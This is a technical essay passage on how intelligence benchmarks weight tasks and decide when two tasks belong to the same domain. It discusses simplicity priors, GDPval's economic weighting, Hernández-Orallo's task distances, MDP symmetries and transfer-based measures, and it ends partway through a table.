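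The total weight of all the variants is therefore at most 2^c times the weight of the original, where c depends on the machine and the labelling scheme but not on e or the number of variants.

Hutter uses the colours of ravens to contrast this with indifference. Someone who considers every proportion of black to other ravens equally likely expects half of all ravens to be black. If they divide the other ravens into white and coloured, and consider every mixture of the three groups equally likely, they expect only a third to be black. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls immunity to this effect regrouping invariance, and notes that simplicity weights have it only approximately.

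The approximation is too loose to guarantee that a ranking stays the same. If c is 10 bits, the variants could weigh 1,024 times as much as the original. In the example with A and B, B overtakes A once language weighs 5/3 as much as board games, so even a constant of one bit, which allows a factor of 2, could reverse the ranking. The sum already contains every variant of every environment, so nobody can add more, but a designer can still change the weights by choosing another reference machine.

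A program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so changing machines changes K(e) by at most the length of a translator. A translator of c bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. Legg and Hutter expected c to be small for reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, described an unreasonable machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where one first action brings full reward forever and another brings none. To build such a machine, it is enough to make every other program about ten bits longer, which reduces the weight of everything else to about a thousandth. Each agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

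Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. With simplicity weights, a score therefore doesn't depend on how someone divides a fixed set of environments, but it still depends on the language used to describe them. Leike and Hutter know of no natural choice of machine. One could require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard.

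Critics have also questioned whether simple environments deserve so much weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This is true, but any weights that sum to 1 over an infinite list must put nearly all of the total on finitely many items, so the objection has to be that the weights favor the wrong environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closer to this objection. It supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. A preference for simple explanations is advice about what to believe, and giving more weight to success in simple environments requires a further argument.

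No program can compute K(e) exactly for every environment, so nobody can calculate universal intelligence directly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. A tester can at best use a finite sample of tasks. For any measure, if the tester draws each task with probability proportional to its weight, a plain average over the sample estimates the weighted score.

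### Frequency

Another option is to weight tasks by the share of an agent's time they take up. If someone spends 20% of the week reading, a designer can divide this into 12% for letters and 8% for books, but the total stays at 20%. Listing the letters twice under different names doesn't increase their total weight, because it adds no hours to the week. Time is a safer basis than the number of occasions, because a game of chess might count as one occasion or as forty, one for each move.

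Ratings of frequency don't add up in this way. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used such ratings in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, to decide which occupations are mostly digital. They took task lists from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates each task's frequency, importance and relevance to an occupation. They divided each rating by its maximum, averaged the three, and scaled the results so that the weights within each occupation summed to one. When an occupation combined several narrower ones, they added the averages for any task the narrower ones shared.

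The weights are added, as a measure requires, but splitting a task can still raise its total weight when the weights come from ratings. Suppose an occupation has two tasks with an average rating of 0.8 each, so each weighs 50%. If the database listed one of them as two narrower tasks, people might rate both as less frequent but just as important and relevant, giving each an average of 0.7. The two parts would then weigh 64% together. Weighting by hours would avoid this problem, because the hours for the parts would add up to the hours for the whole.

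One advantage of frequency over Kolmogorov complexity is that people can measure it, for example by keeping a diary. Deciding whose surroundings should count is harder. If each agent's own surroundings supply the weights, a bee scores very well because it spends its life on tasks that bees are good at. The measure would then miss the breadth that Yudkowsky wanted to capture when he compared bees with humans. Agents also choose their surroundings to some extent, so a person who can't read may arrange a life that requires little reading. Using the same surroundings for every agent would make scores comparable, but the designer has to choose those surroundings, and an office and a forest would give different rankings. Frequency also gives little weight to rare but important tasks, such as a pilot's emergency landings.

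### Economic value

Weights based on economic value can account for rare tasks that people pay a lot for, and these weights are also additive. If a statistical office splits an occupation with $60 billion in annual wages into two with $40 billion and $20 billion, their combined share of all wages stays the same.

GDPval uses economic value to select occupations but weights them equally in its headline score. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP, and within them the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. The public part of the benchmark has five tasks per occupation, or 220 in total. Experts compare each model's work with a human professional's nine times per task, and the headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Every task therefore has a weight of 1/220, and every occupation 1/44, or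 about 2.3%, whatever its wages.

Weighting tasks by value instead of equally could make a large difference. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in its occupation. The values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a mean of about $398. The most valuable task would count for 4.7% of the total instead of 0.45%, and the least valuable for about 0.01%. The models would probably score lower, because they won more often on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones, and longer tasks tend to be worth more.

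Equal counting also makes the score depend on how statisticians classify jobs. If they split one of the 44 occupations and both halves stayed in the benchmark with five tasks each, that line of work would rise from 1/44 to 2/45 of the total. Splitting a sector can also change which occupations are included, even though the sector's total value stays the same. A sector with 8% of GDP passes the 5% threshold, but if it were split into two sectors with 4% each, neither would pass and all of its occupations would be removed.

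Adding tasks has a similar effect. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 further tasks that add 36 occupations missing from GDPval, and states that they are not a GDP-weighted sample. Its reported results use only the original 220 tasks. If someone pooled the two sets and counted every task equally, the weight of an original occupation with no new tasks would fall from 2.3% to about 1.7%, even though the economy had not changed.

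Weighting by economic value requires knowing how often people do each task as well as the task's dollar value. A $13 task that someone does on 250 working days a year adds up to $3,250, nearly as much as the most expensive task in the benchmark done once. Multiplying value by frequency gives the total that people pay for that kind of work. Within one occupation, where every hour earns the same wage, this is equivalent to weighting by time.

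Prices have the advantage of reflecting the choices of many people rather than one designer's opinion, but they also reflect scarcity and how much money buyers have. Caring for one's own children has no price, so it would get no weight. The wages paid for the parts of a job add up to the wages paid for the whole, but the benefits often don't, since half a bridge is of little use to anyone. Prices also change. If machines learn to do a task cheaply and its price falls faster than demand for it grows, the task loses weight, so a machine's score could fall because machines had become good at what it does.

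## Telling domains apart by the structure of their tasks

A designer can use time or wages to decide how much a task matters, but not to decide whether two tasks are really different. A test might list choosing the plate with fewer nuts and choosing the card with fewer dots as separate tasks, although anyone who can count can do both. This suggests grouping tasks by how an agent can solve them. Two tasks belong together if one *policy* (a procedure for carrying out a task) solves both. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, turned this idea into a measure of the distance between tasks.

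### Difficulty as the cost of a search

The construction in *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) starts with task difficulty. A task can have many instances. Addition, for example, includes every possible sum. A policy's result on a task is its expected score over the instances, from 0 to 1. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and a policy is acceptable if its result is at least 1 − ε.

Suppose someone looks for an acceptable policy by trying computer programs in order of length. There are about 2^L programs of L bits, so finding one of that length takes about 2^L attempts. If each attempt runs for S steps, the search takes about 2^L × S steps. Difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of this number for the policy that makes it smallest:

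h(task) = smallest value of L + log₂ S among all acceptable policies

A policy that is 5 bits long and runs for 8 steps gives a difficulty of 5 + log₂ 8 = 8, which corresponds to a search of 256 steps. Each further unit of difficulty doubles the search.

When luck affects the results, the searcher also has to repeat each trial to make sure that a policy is good enough. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a longer version of the paper, shows how this adds to the difficulty, using a 10-bit policy that runs for 200 steps. If the policy always scores 1 and the threshold is 0.5, four trials are enough and the difficulty is 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, the searcher needs an estimated 93 trials and the difficulty rises to 24.2.

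### Mixtures, covering and distance

Hernández-Orallo compares two tasks by mixing them. Before each trial, a biased coin determines which task the agent gets, and a policy for the mixture has to handle both. A task is decomposable into two others if it is the same as some mixture of them.

With zero tolerance, an acceptable policy must be perfect on both tasks, so the coin's bias doesn't matter as long as both tasks can come up. Apart from small differences in running time, the mixture is at least as difficult as the harder task. The first task *covers* the second if the mixture is no more difficult than the first task alone. In that case, the best policy for the first task also works for the second. Two tasks are equivalent if each covers the other.

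The distance between two tasks is

d = 2 × h(even mixture) − h(first task) − h(second task)

Suppose the tasks have difficulties of 10 and 8.

| Relation between the tasks | Difficulty of the even mixture | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The first covers the second | 10 | 2 |
| They share part of a solution | 14 | 10 |
| They share nothing, and difficulties add | 18 | 18 |

The distance between two tasks is the extra effort their mixture requires over the first task alone, plus the extra effort it requires over the second alone. Suppose the first task takes an effort of 10 and the second takes 8. The distance is 0 + 2 = 2 if the first task covers the second, and 8 + 10 = 18 if they share nothing. Equivalent tasks have a distance of zero.

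Difficulties add in full only if program length accounts for nearly all of them. Suppose the first policy is 6 bits long and takes 16 steps, and the second is 5 bits long and takes 8. A program containing both is about 11 bits long, but it runs only one of them on each trial, so it takes 12 steps on average. The mixture's difficulty is then about 14.6 instead of the sum of 18, and the distance is 11.2.

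The result also depends on how the agent searches. If length accounts for all of the difficulty, an agent that searches for both policies at once must try about 2^18, or 262,144, programs. Hernández-Orallo points out that when two tasks follow one another and the agent can see how well it does on each, it can search for the policies separately, which takes 2^10 + 2^8, or 1,280, attempts. The base-2 logarithm of 1,280 is 10.3, so two unrelated tasks would look almost as close as if the first covered the second. Most agents can tell chess from translation and learn them separately, so the large distance between unrelated tasks comes partly from assuming that the agent searches for both policies at once.

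The measure also works much less well when one task is far easier than the other, because most of the distance then comes from the gap in difficulty and very little from the kind of task. If the difficulties are 10 and 1, the distance is 9 when the harder task covers the easier one and 11 when they share nothing. If both difficulties are 10, the distances in those two cases are 0 and 20.

Even then, equivalence doesn't always divide tasks into separate groups. Imagine three card-sorting tasks. Only colour matters in the first, and only shape matters in the second. In the third, every red card is a circle and every blue card is a square, so either rule works. Suppose each rule has a difficulty of 10, the two rules share nothing, and a symbol shows which rule applies when the first two tasks are mixed. The third task is then at distance 0 from each of the first two, but they are at distance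 20 from each other. Any partition that keeps the third task with everything equivalent to it must therefore put the colour task and the shape task in the same domain.

### Splitting addition

Hernández-Orallo gives the example of splitting addition into sums of the form 0 + x and all other sums. Sums with 0 are easy, since the agent only has to repeat the other number. Removing them doesn't make the remaining sums easier, because those still require a general method for adding. The remaining task is therefore as difficult as addition as a whole, and the method that solves it also solves the sums with 0.

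If the rest has a difficulty of 10 and 0 + x has a difficulty of 3, the distance between them is 7. A designer who considers only distance might count two domains. Covering gives a better answer here, because the rest already requires everything that 0 + x requires.

However, a rule that merged tasks whenever one covered another would merge too many. A task made up of all school arithmetic covers both addition and division, so the rule would merge all three even if neither addition nor division covered the other. Hernández-Orallo asks whether some tasks cover a great many others, which is what psychologists look for in general intelligence. If one task in a test covered all the others, the rule would merge the whole test into a single domain.

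Whether the parts of a task are equivalent depends on how the designer splits it. If addition is split by whether the first number is odd or even, both parts presumably still require the general method, so they are equivalent and the split does no harm. A designer can keep splitting this way forever, because each part still contains infinitely many sums. But splitting a task into single questions changes what solving them requires. If the only question is 6 ÷ 3, the shortest policy is to answer 2. That policy also solves a task consisting only of 1252 ÷ 626, so the two tasks are equivalent. A task consisting only of 8 ÷ 2 is not equivalent to them, because its answer is different. When each task is a single question, the method groups tasks by their answers instead of by the skill a person would use.

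The best policy for a large task may itself contain such pieces. In Hernández-Orallo's version of addition, small numbers come up most often, so memorizing 1 + 5 and using the general method for the rest may save effort. He notes that this agrees with many studies of how people add.

### Comparing solutions instead of descriptions

Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights depend on the length of a task's description. Hernández-Orallo compares policies because tasks with similar descriptions can have very different solutions. For example, multiplying two primes and factoring their product can be described in almost the same words, but factoring is far harder for large numbers.

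Tasks with very different descriptions can also share a solution. In one of Hernández-Orallo's example tasks, the agent must produce the same long text on every attempt, and it is shown the correct text after each one. Two such tasks with unrelated texts have long and unrelated descriptions, but an agent with memory can solve both by copying the text it was shown after the previous attempt.

"The Arrangement of Abilities", a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), uses this approach to arrange abilities, comparing tasks by how similar their acceptable policies are. This doesn't require a population of test-takers. Psychologists usually infer that two tasks draw on the same ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Such correlations depend on who takes the test, and a population of machines might produce different ones.

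The next chapter, *General Intelligence* (2017), concludes that one could in principle build a hierarchy of abilities this way by first sorting the tasks by difficulty, then grouping the closest tasks, and then grouping those groups. But Hernández-Orallo adds that any such classification needs further criteria and is to some extent arbitrary. Suppose reading and spelling are 4 apart and chess is 12 from both. A designer who merges tasks less than 5 apart gets two domains, while one who merges tasks less than 3 apart gets three. The distances alone don't determine which cut-off to use.

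### The same problem with different labels

A stricter approach groups tasks only if they are exactly the same problem. It applies to *Markov decision processes*, a standard way of describing tasks in which an agent makes a series of decisions. Each one lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the expected reward. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, call two such processes isomorphic if their states and actions can be matched one to one so that every probability and reward is the same.

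Suppose one environment is a lift that starts on the ground floor and the other is a heater that starts cold. Each gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when the agent reaches the last state.

| Lift | Result | Heater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground floor, press "up" | Middle floor | Cold, press red | Warm |
| Ground floor, press "down" | Ground floor | Cold, press blue | Cold |
| Middle floor, press "up" | Top floor, reward 1 | Warm, press blue | Hot, reward 1 |
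| Middle floor, press "down" | Ground floor | Warm, press red | Cold |

The lift and the heater are the same problem. "Up" corresponds to red when the heater is cold and to blue when it is warm. Anyone with the full table can translate the best policy for the lift (pressing "up" twice) into the best policy for the heater (pressing red, then blue).

Agents can still score differently on the two tasks. An agent that always presses the first button listed reaches the top floor in one but never makes the heater hot in the other, so isomorphic tasks need not be copies. Hernández-Orallo's distance takes the labels into account, because a policy for the mixture must include the translation. If each task has a difficulty of 100 and the translation adds 3, the mixture has a difficulty of 103 and the distance is 6. When the translation is long, as between two human languages, learning the labels may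 take most of the effort.

A *homomorphism* is a more flexible match that can also merge states. In Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms*, each action in the simpler model must have the same expected reward as the original action it corresponds to, and its probability of leading to a merged state must equal the total probability that the original action leads to any of the states merged into it. Their example is a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal with the goal on it. Going east from one square is equivalent to going north from its mirror image, so the model can treat the two squares as one, and the best policy for the smaller model translates back into a best policy for the original. A homomorphism can also remove an irrelevant number from the corner of a screen. Two environments that reduce to the same smallest model are then the same problem with different details.

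*Bisimulation* is a related idea that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces to work by Milner and Park in 1980 and 1981 on programs that run at the same time. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. Definitions differ on whether matching actions must have the same name. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) requires the same name, which would keep the lift and the heater separate. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) allows differently named actions to match and applies bisimulation to two whole processes. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), a homomorphism that must preserve action names reduces to ordinary bisimulation.

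All these exact matches are fragile. If going east succeeds 90% of the time and going north 80%, the two squares in the grid are no longer equivalent. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that slight numerical differences can completely change how bisimulation groups the states. A rule that deletes only exact copies has the same problem with near-copies. The conditions for an exact match can also be stricter than a useful simplification requires. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) describes simplified models that meet its own standard even though no homomorphism or bisimulation links them to the original.

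Ravindran and Barto therefore also allow approximate matches, and limit how much an agent can lose by using them:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2]

Here γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, Kᵣ is the largest error in the rewards, Kₚ is the largest total error in the probabilities for any action, and δ is the range of rewards. In the grid, averaging 90% and 80% to 85% gives Kₚ = 0.1. If the rewards match exactly and range from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 2 when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0.9, the bound on the loss rises to 9 out of a possible 10, which guarantees very little. Since an approximate homomorphism exists between any two processes, the designer must again decide how much error is acceptable.

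Exact matching can also take a lot of work. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove that finding the symmetries of a process is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. Existing programs usually solve that problem well, but the designer first has to write every task as a list of states. Hernández-Orallo objects that many tests for people and animals, such as translating a text or reacting quickly to a signal, don't fit this form. Exact matching is most useful for catching relabelled tasks. It can't show that chess is closer to draughts than to cooking, because no two of them match exactly.

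### Tests on neural networks

The mixture can be tried on real benchmarks by training a neural network in place of searching for the best program. Pereyda and Holder (2020), in *Measuring the Relative Similarity and Difficulty Between AI Benchmark Problems*, trained one network on each test separately and another on an even mixture of the two. Let V₁ be the score on the easier test, V₂ the score on the harder one, and V₁₂ the score on the mixture. When V₁₂ is between the other two, their formula simplifies to

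similarity = (V₁ + V₂ − 2V₁₂) ÷ (V₁ − V₂)

The most similar pair of image tests was CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both ask what a small photograph shows, with 10 and 100 possible answers respectively. Their similarity was 0.65, compared with 0.17 for CIFAR-100 and a test of handwritten digits. These results look sensible, but the formula oddly gives a higher similarity when the network does worse on the mixture. If learning one test had no effect on the other, the network would score halfway between its scores on the separate tests, V₁ and V₂, and the similarity would be 0. The similarity approaches 1 as the mixed score falls to that of the harder test. The network's accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100, so a similarity of 0.65 means that it got about 55% on the mixture, below the midpoint of 65%.

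The measure thus treats two tests as similar when mixing them lowers the scores. That can work if similar tests are easy to confuse. For example, a truck from one set of photographs might be mistaken for a pickup from the other. Hernández-Orallo also warns that similar tasks can be hard to tell apart and may take much more effort when mixed, but in his formula the extra effort would make them more distant. Smaller training sets may also have lowered the mixed scores, because the mixture had only half as many examples of each test.

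A weak network can also distort the result. CIFAR-100 came out as similar to CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, as to CIFAR-10. The other three image tests had similarities to CartPole of only about 0.08. Pereyda and Holder blame their network, which scored 0.10 on CartPole, where random play gets about 0.063 and perfect play gets 1. In a separate experiment with ten simple control problems and games, only half came out as perfectly similar to themselves. Pereyda and Holder suggest weighting each test by how different it is from the rest, but weights based on these distances would be unreliable.

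*A starting point for making sense of task structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking inside a network to see how much computation two tasks share. For example, one could disable each part of the network in turn and record how much worse the network does at each task. If the same parts matter for both, the tasks are close. This method doesn't require finding the best policy, but it measures how one system solves the tasks, and another may solve them differently. That is a problem for a test that compares agents, because it needs one set of domains for all of them. The post suggests that finding the same structure in many systems could be evidence that it belongs to the tasks.

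### What the distance depends on

Finding the best policy is the hardest part of the original construction. If difficulty counted only program length, no program could compute it for every task. Counting running time as well makes a step-by-step search possible, but Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the search may need a lot of computation for many tasks.

Rough estimates of difficulty can be misleading because the distance is a difference. Any known policy gives an upper limit on a task's difficulty, but a shorter one may exist. In the example with difficulties of 10 and 8, suppose the first task covers the second, but the best policy that the designer finds for the mixture has a difficulty of 13. The estimated distance is then 8 instead of 2. Missing the best policy for one of the separate tasks would lower the estimate, so the designer can't be sure whether the estimate is too high or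 too low.

The choice of reference machine affects these distances, as it does simplicity weights. If a new machine makes every program 5 bits longer, the distance doesn't change, because the 10 bits added to the doubled mixture term cancel the 5 bits added for each of the two tasks. But a machine with a built-in instruction for addition makes some policies much shorter and leaves others unchanged. If changing machines can raise or lower each difficulty by up to c, the distance can change by up to 4c. If c is 5, the distance can change by up to 20, which is more than the range from 2 to 18 in the first example.

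The tolerance can change which tasks belong together. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, animals in an experiment choose the panel with fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more of them. A program that samples 50 random points on each panel and picks the less dark one is still right about 85% of the time. Many studies accept 80% as success, and by that standard a method for comparing darkness also solves the number task, but with a tolerance close to zero the agent has to count.

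A generous tolerance also lets an agent neglect the harder task in a mixture. A policy that scores 0.8 on one task and 0.4 on the other averages 0.6 in an even mixture, which may be enough. If the tolerance is high enough, every difficulty and every distance is close to zero. Zero tolerance avoids this, but then a single question that no policy can answer makes the difficulty infinite and leaves the distance undefined.

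The number of other tasks that a task covers is not a reliable measure of its breadth, because a designer can divide those other tasks without end and the count depends on how they are divided. The number of domains has the same problem. Hernández-Orallo thinks that studying how difficulty changes as tasks are combined and divided could lead to a proper definition of breadth. He also allows that it could show that breadth is not a meaningful notion, in which case a designer might do better to replace domains with levels of difficulty.

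## Telling domains apart by transfer of learning

Hernández-Orallo's distances between tasks depend on the best possible policies, which a test designer can rarely find. It is easier to observe how much learning one task helps with another. Someone who has learned to add in pencil needs no lessons to add in ink, so the designer has little reason to count the two as separate domains, even if they have different names.

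### When two domains are separate

In his Arbital article *Distances between cognitive domains*, Yudkowsky calls two domains separate if an agent can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing the other.

His example of domains that are not separate is blue cars and red cars, which he describes as close in several senses. The simplest or most easily discovered way to predict or handle blue cars nearly always works for red ones. A full description of an agent that can reason about blue cars is almost the same as one of an agent that can reason about red cars. An agent that has learned about blue cars also needs little or no further learning to deal with red ones, unless it has a built-in block against red cars. In that case, the distance between the domains grows only by the work needed to find and remove the block.

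The first sense compares methods, as covering between tasks does. The amount of further learning is more practical, because a tester can measure it without knowing the best method.

The definition makes it easy to split a domain, since independence in one direction is enough. Adding zero, for example, would be separate from the rest of addition, because a child can learn it without learning to add in general. Measuring how much is left to learn avoids this problem, since it considers both directions.

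### One competence or many

Few people would argue about the cars. Yudkowsky calls the harder cases theory-laden, because the answer depends on one's theory of how minds work. Is an AI that is good at designing cars close to being able to design aeroplanes? If it surpasses people at designing cars and their software, will it also be at least as good as people at finding new mathematical proofs? Does it need most of the knowledge needed to understand and manipulate human psychology? The answers depend on how the learner works, so nobody can find them just by examining cars, aeroplanes and proofs.

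People who believe in general intelligence expect the most natural designs to apply the same general learning methods to every domain. On this view, it would take a strange design to produce a machine that surpasses people at designing cars and writing car software but could not easily learn to prove theorems. General learning methods would also explain why humans are better than chimpanzees at so many apparently different things.

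If one competence solves every problem, there are only one or a few domains. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an online essay that starts from Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, draws this conclusion for prediction, since improving a universal method would improve prediction everywhere. If good prediction instead requires many narrow methods, getting better in one domain may not help in another.

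There is also evidence for the opposing view. Yudkowsky mentions chess programs that beat every human but can't play Go, and AlphaGo, which plays Go but can't drive a car. These examples might lead someone to think that humans use general intelligence for everything because they have no other tool. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that general mechanisms gain their breadth "only at the price of broad ineptitude". *Evolution of Domain-Generality* quotes and rejects this view, arguing that general learning evolved for problems that did not keep recurring in our ancestors' environment. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that humans are far from fully general, since we would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen program will do.

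Brain damage provides some evidence for narrow methods. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes people who can tell objects apart but not faces, and a much rarer condition with the reverse pattern. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. So two skills can use separate machinery in an adult even if the same general learning process produced both.

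Language models that handle both mathematics and code support the first view more than AlphaGo did, though their training data usually includes a great deal of both. In any case, test designers can't assume that domains merge into one for every agent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify conclusions about an AI system's abilities on other types of task.

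### Counting only what an agent must learn anew

The *transfer* from task X to task Y is the proportion of the cost of learning Y that an agent saves by having learned X:

transfer from X to Y = 1 − (cost of learning Y after X ÷ cost of learning Y from scratch)

The effort of learning can be measured in hours, examples or computing steps. Transfer is 0 if X makes no difference, 1 if it leaves nothing to learn, and negative if it makes learning harder. The formula leaves out the effort of learning X, which a test would already have counted. A developer deciding whether to teach X as preparation would include it. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) includes it when measuring how much training a language model needs if it is first trained on artificial data.

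A designer can turn transfer into weights by weighting each task in proportion to how much new learning it requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that board games take 100 hours to learn, reading takes another 100, and writing takes no further time after reading. The weights are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Agent A from the earlier example still leads agent B by 0.60 to 0.50, even though the designer has split language into reading and writing.

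The second task usually requires some new learning, so the credit depends on the order in which the tasks are learned. Suppose learning to read takes 100 hours from scratch but 40 after learning to write, while learning to write takes 80 hours from scratch but 20 after learning to read.

| Order of learning | New hours for reading | New hours for writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading first | 100 | 20 | 120 |
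| Writing first | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 120 |

Reading gets 83% of the weight in the first order and 33% in the second, for an average of 58%. The same method works for any number of tasks, by listing every possible order and averaging the new hours for each task. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors. The average also gives some weight to both parts of a pair like blue cars and red cars. If red cars always came second, an agent with a block against them would lose no points for failing on them.

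However, averaging over orders isn't copy invariant. If the designer adds a copy of the reading test, writing comes first in a third of the possible orders instead of half. Writing's average falls from 50 hours to 40, and the total for reading rises from 70 to 80.

The effect is larger when the domains have more in common. Suppose ten domains all require the same general method, which takes 900 hours to learn, and each takes another 10 hours for its own details. Averaging over orders gives each domain 10% of the weight. If the designer copies one of them, the pair gets 17.4%, almost as much as the 18.2% under equal weighting. So if Yudkowsky is right about general intelligence, averaging over orders offers little protection against copying. Giving an original and its copies a single place in the order would restore the old weights, but the designer would then have to decide how similar two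 tasks must be to share a place.

### Generalization difficulty

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures new learning by the length of programs. The *generalization difficulty* from one task to another is

H(solution to the second, given the solution to the first) ÷ H(solution to the second)

where H is Kolmogorov complexity. If the solution to the second task takes 200 bits from scratch but only 50 bits given the first solution, the difficulty is 0.25. In terms of transfer, the first solution saves three quarters of the cost. Chollet mostly applies the idea within a single task, by asking how much one must change the shortest program that does perfectly in training to make it good enough for the final test.

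He defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. A task contributes more to the score if it involves high generalization difficulty, and less if the system needs a lot of prior knowledge and experience to master it:

contribution = value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The score is the average contribution over a chosen set of tasks, taking into account the different courses of training a system might go through.

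This doesn't stop a copied task from counting twice. For simplicity, Chollet returns the system to its starting state before each new task, so the system has to learn the copy from scratch and earns the same credit again. A designer could keep the ranking the same by halving the value of both the original and the copy, but would have to recognize the copy first.

Chollet notes that one could extend the definition to systems that keep learning from task to task. A system that remembered the original would have nothing new to learn from the copy, so the copy would contribute nothing but still count as a task in the average. If the original contributed 1, the average over the two tasks would be 0.5. A system that forgot everything after each task would learn the copy from scratch, earn another 1 and average 1. It would score higher than the system that remembered, so a lifelong version of the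 definition would need a different way of combining the contributions.

### The g-index

Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, so Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, replaced it with a direct comparison of programs. In their test, a system receives a request in English and writes a program made up of standard steps, such as opening a web page or saving a file, with links that show how data passes between them. To compare two programs, they match as many steps as possible while keeping the links the same, and give each matched pair a similarity from 0 to 1. The divergence is

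1 − (sum of the similarities)² ÷ (steps in the first program × steps in the second)

If two programs have four steps each and three steps match exactly, the divergence is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44. A new task's *domain distance* is the smallest divergence between its program and the program for any task in the system's training.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues group tasks into one domain when their average divergence is at most about 0.15. In their example with seven domains, the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 within domains and from 0.30 to 0.99 between them. The cut-off is therefore at the top of the range within domains, with a clear gap only above it. Seven domains are also a small sample. The closest two, searching Google with and without saving the results to a file, would merge if the cut-off were slightly above 0.3.

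The grouping affects only how the g-index treats training. The final score is a plain average over the test tasks, so a copied test task counts twice even if the program comparison gives a divergence of zero.

The score also depends on how the designer divides the training tasks into domains. A domain with n training tasks gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + log₂ n), which is meant to penalize systems that need many examples. A domain of eight tasks has a weight of 1/4, but splitting it into two domains of four gives each a weight of 1/3, or 2/3 in total. The other parts of the formula don't offset this increase. If every domain had eight training tasks, splitting each one this way would raise the g-index by at least 60%, even though the system, training and test stayed the same.

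The divergence also does not measure learning directly. Two programs with no steps in common may be easy to learn together because both rely on understanding the same kind of request. To find out whether they are, one has to train a learner on one task and test it on the other.

### Identical elements

The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth ran such experiments on people in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They tested people on several skills, gave them practice in one, and then tested them again.

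In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and retook the original test without checking. The median subject's error fell by about half on rectangles like those used in practice, but only by about a fifth on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size. Two of the six got worse at the other shapes.

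In another experiment, five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s. Their accuracy improved most on words with s and p and words with e and r, when the pages looked like those they had practised on. Some of the gain in speed on the tests came from taking them twice, since eight people who had no practice in between also became 5% to 14% faster.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two skills share "identical elements". For example, both marking tasks involve looking for the letter s. One person who guessed areas learned to correct a general tendency to err in one direction, which helped with every shape.

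If a designer could list every element a test requires and count each one once, a copied task would add nothing, but it is unclear where the list would end. Thorndike and Woodworth doubted that even the ability to judge areas was a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Those figures come from only ten guesses for each area, but in four of the six sets of guesses, the differences between neighbouring areas were too large to explain by chance. If practice at judging one area hardly improves judgement of the next, dividing tasks by transfer could produce an enormous number of domains.

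In *Taskonomy* (2018), Amir Zamir and colleagues trained neural networks on 26 visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding edges, and measured how useful each network's internal representation was for the other tasks. They then chose which tasks to learn by transfer from others. This let them solve a set of ten tasks with about a third of the labelled examples needed to train on each separately, and the resulting networks performed almost as well. A test made of ten named tasks can therefore require much less new learning than ten unrelated tasks would.

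### Transfer in one direction

If mathematics belongs in the same domain as logic, then logic belongs in the same domain as mathematics, but learning can transfer from one field to another without transferring back. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 problems from one field at a time, rewarding it for correct answers, and then tested it on several fields.

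| Training | Gain in mathematics (points) | Gain in logic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 76.6 |

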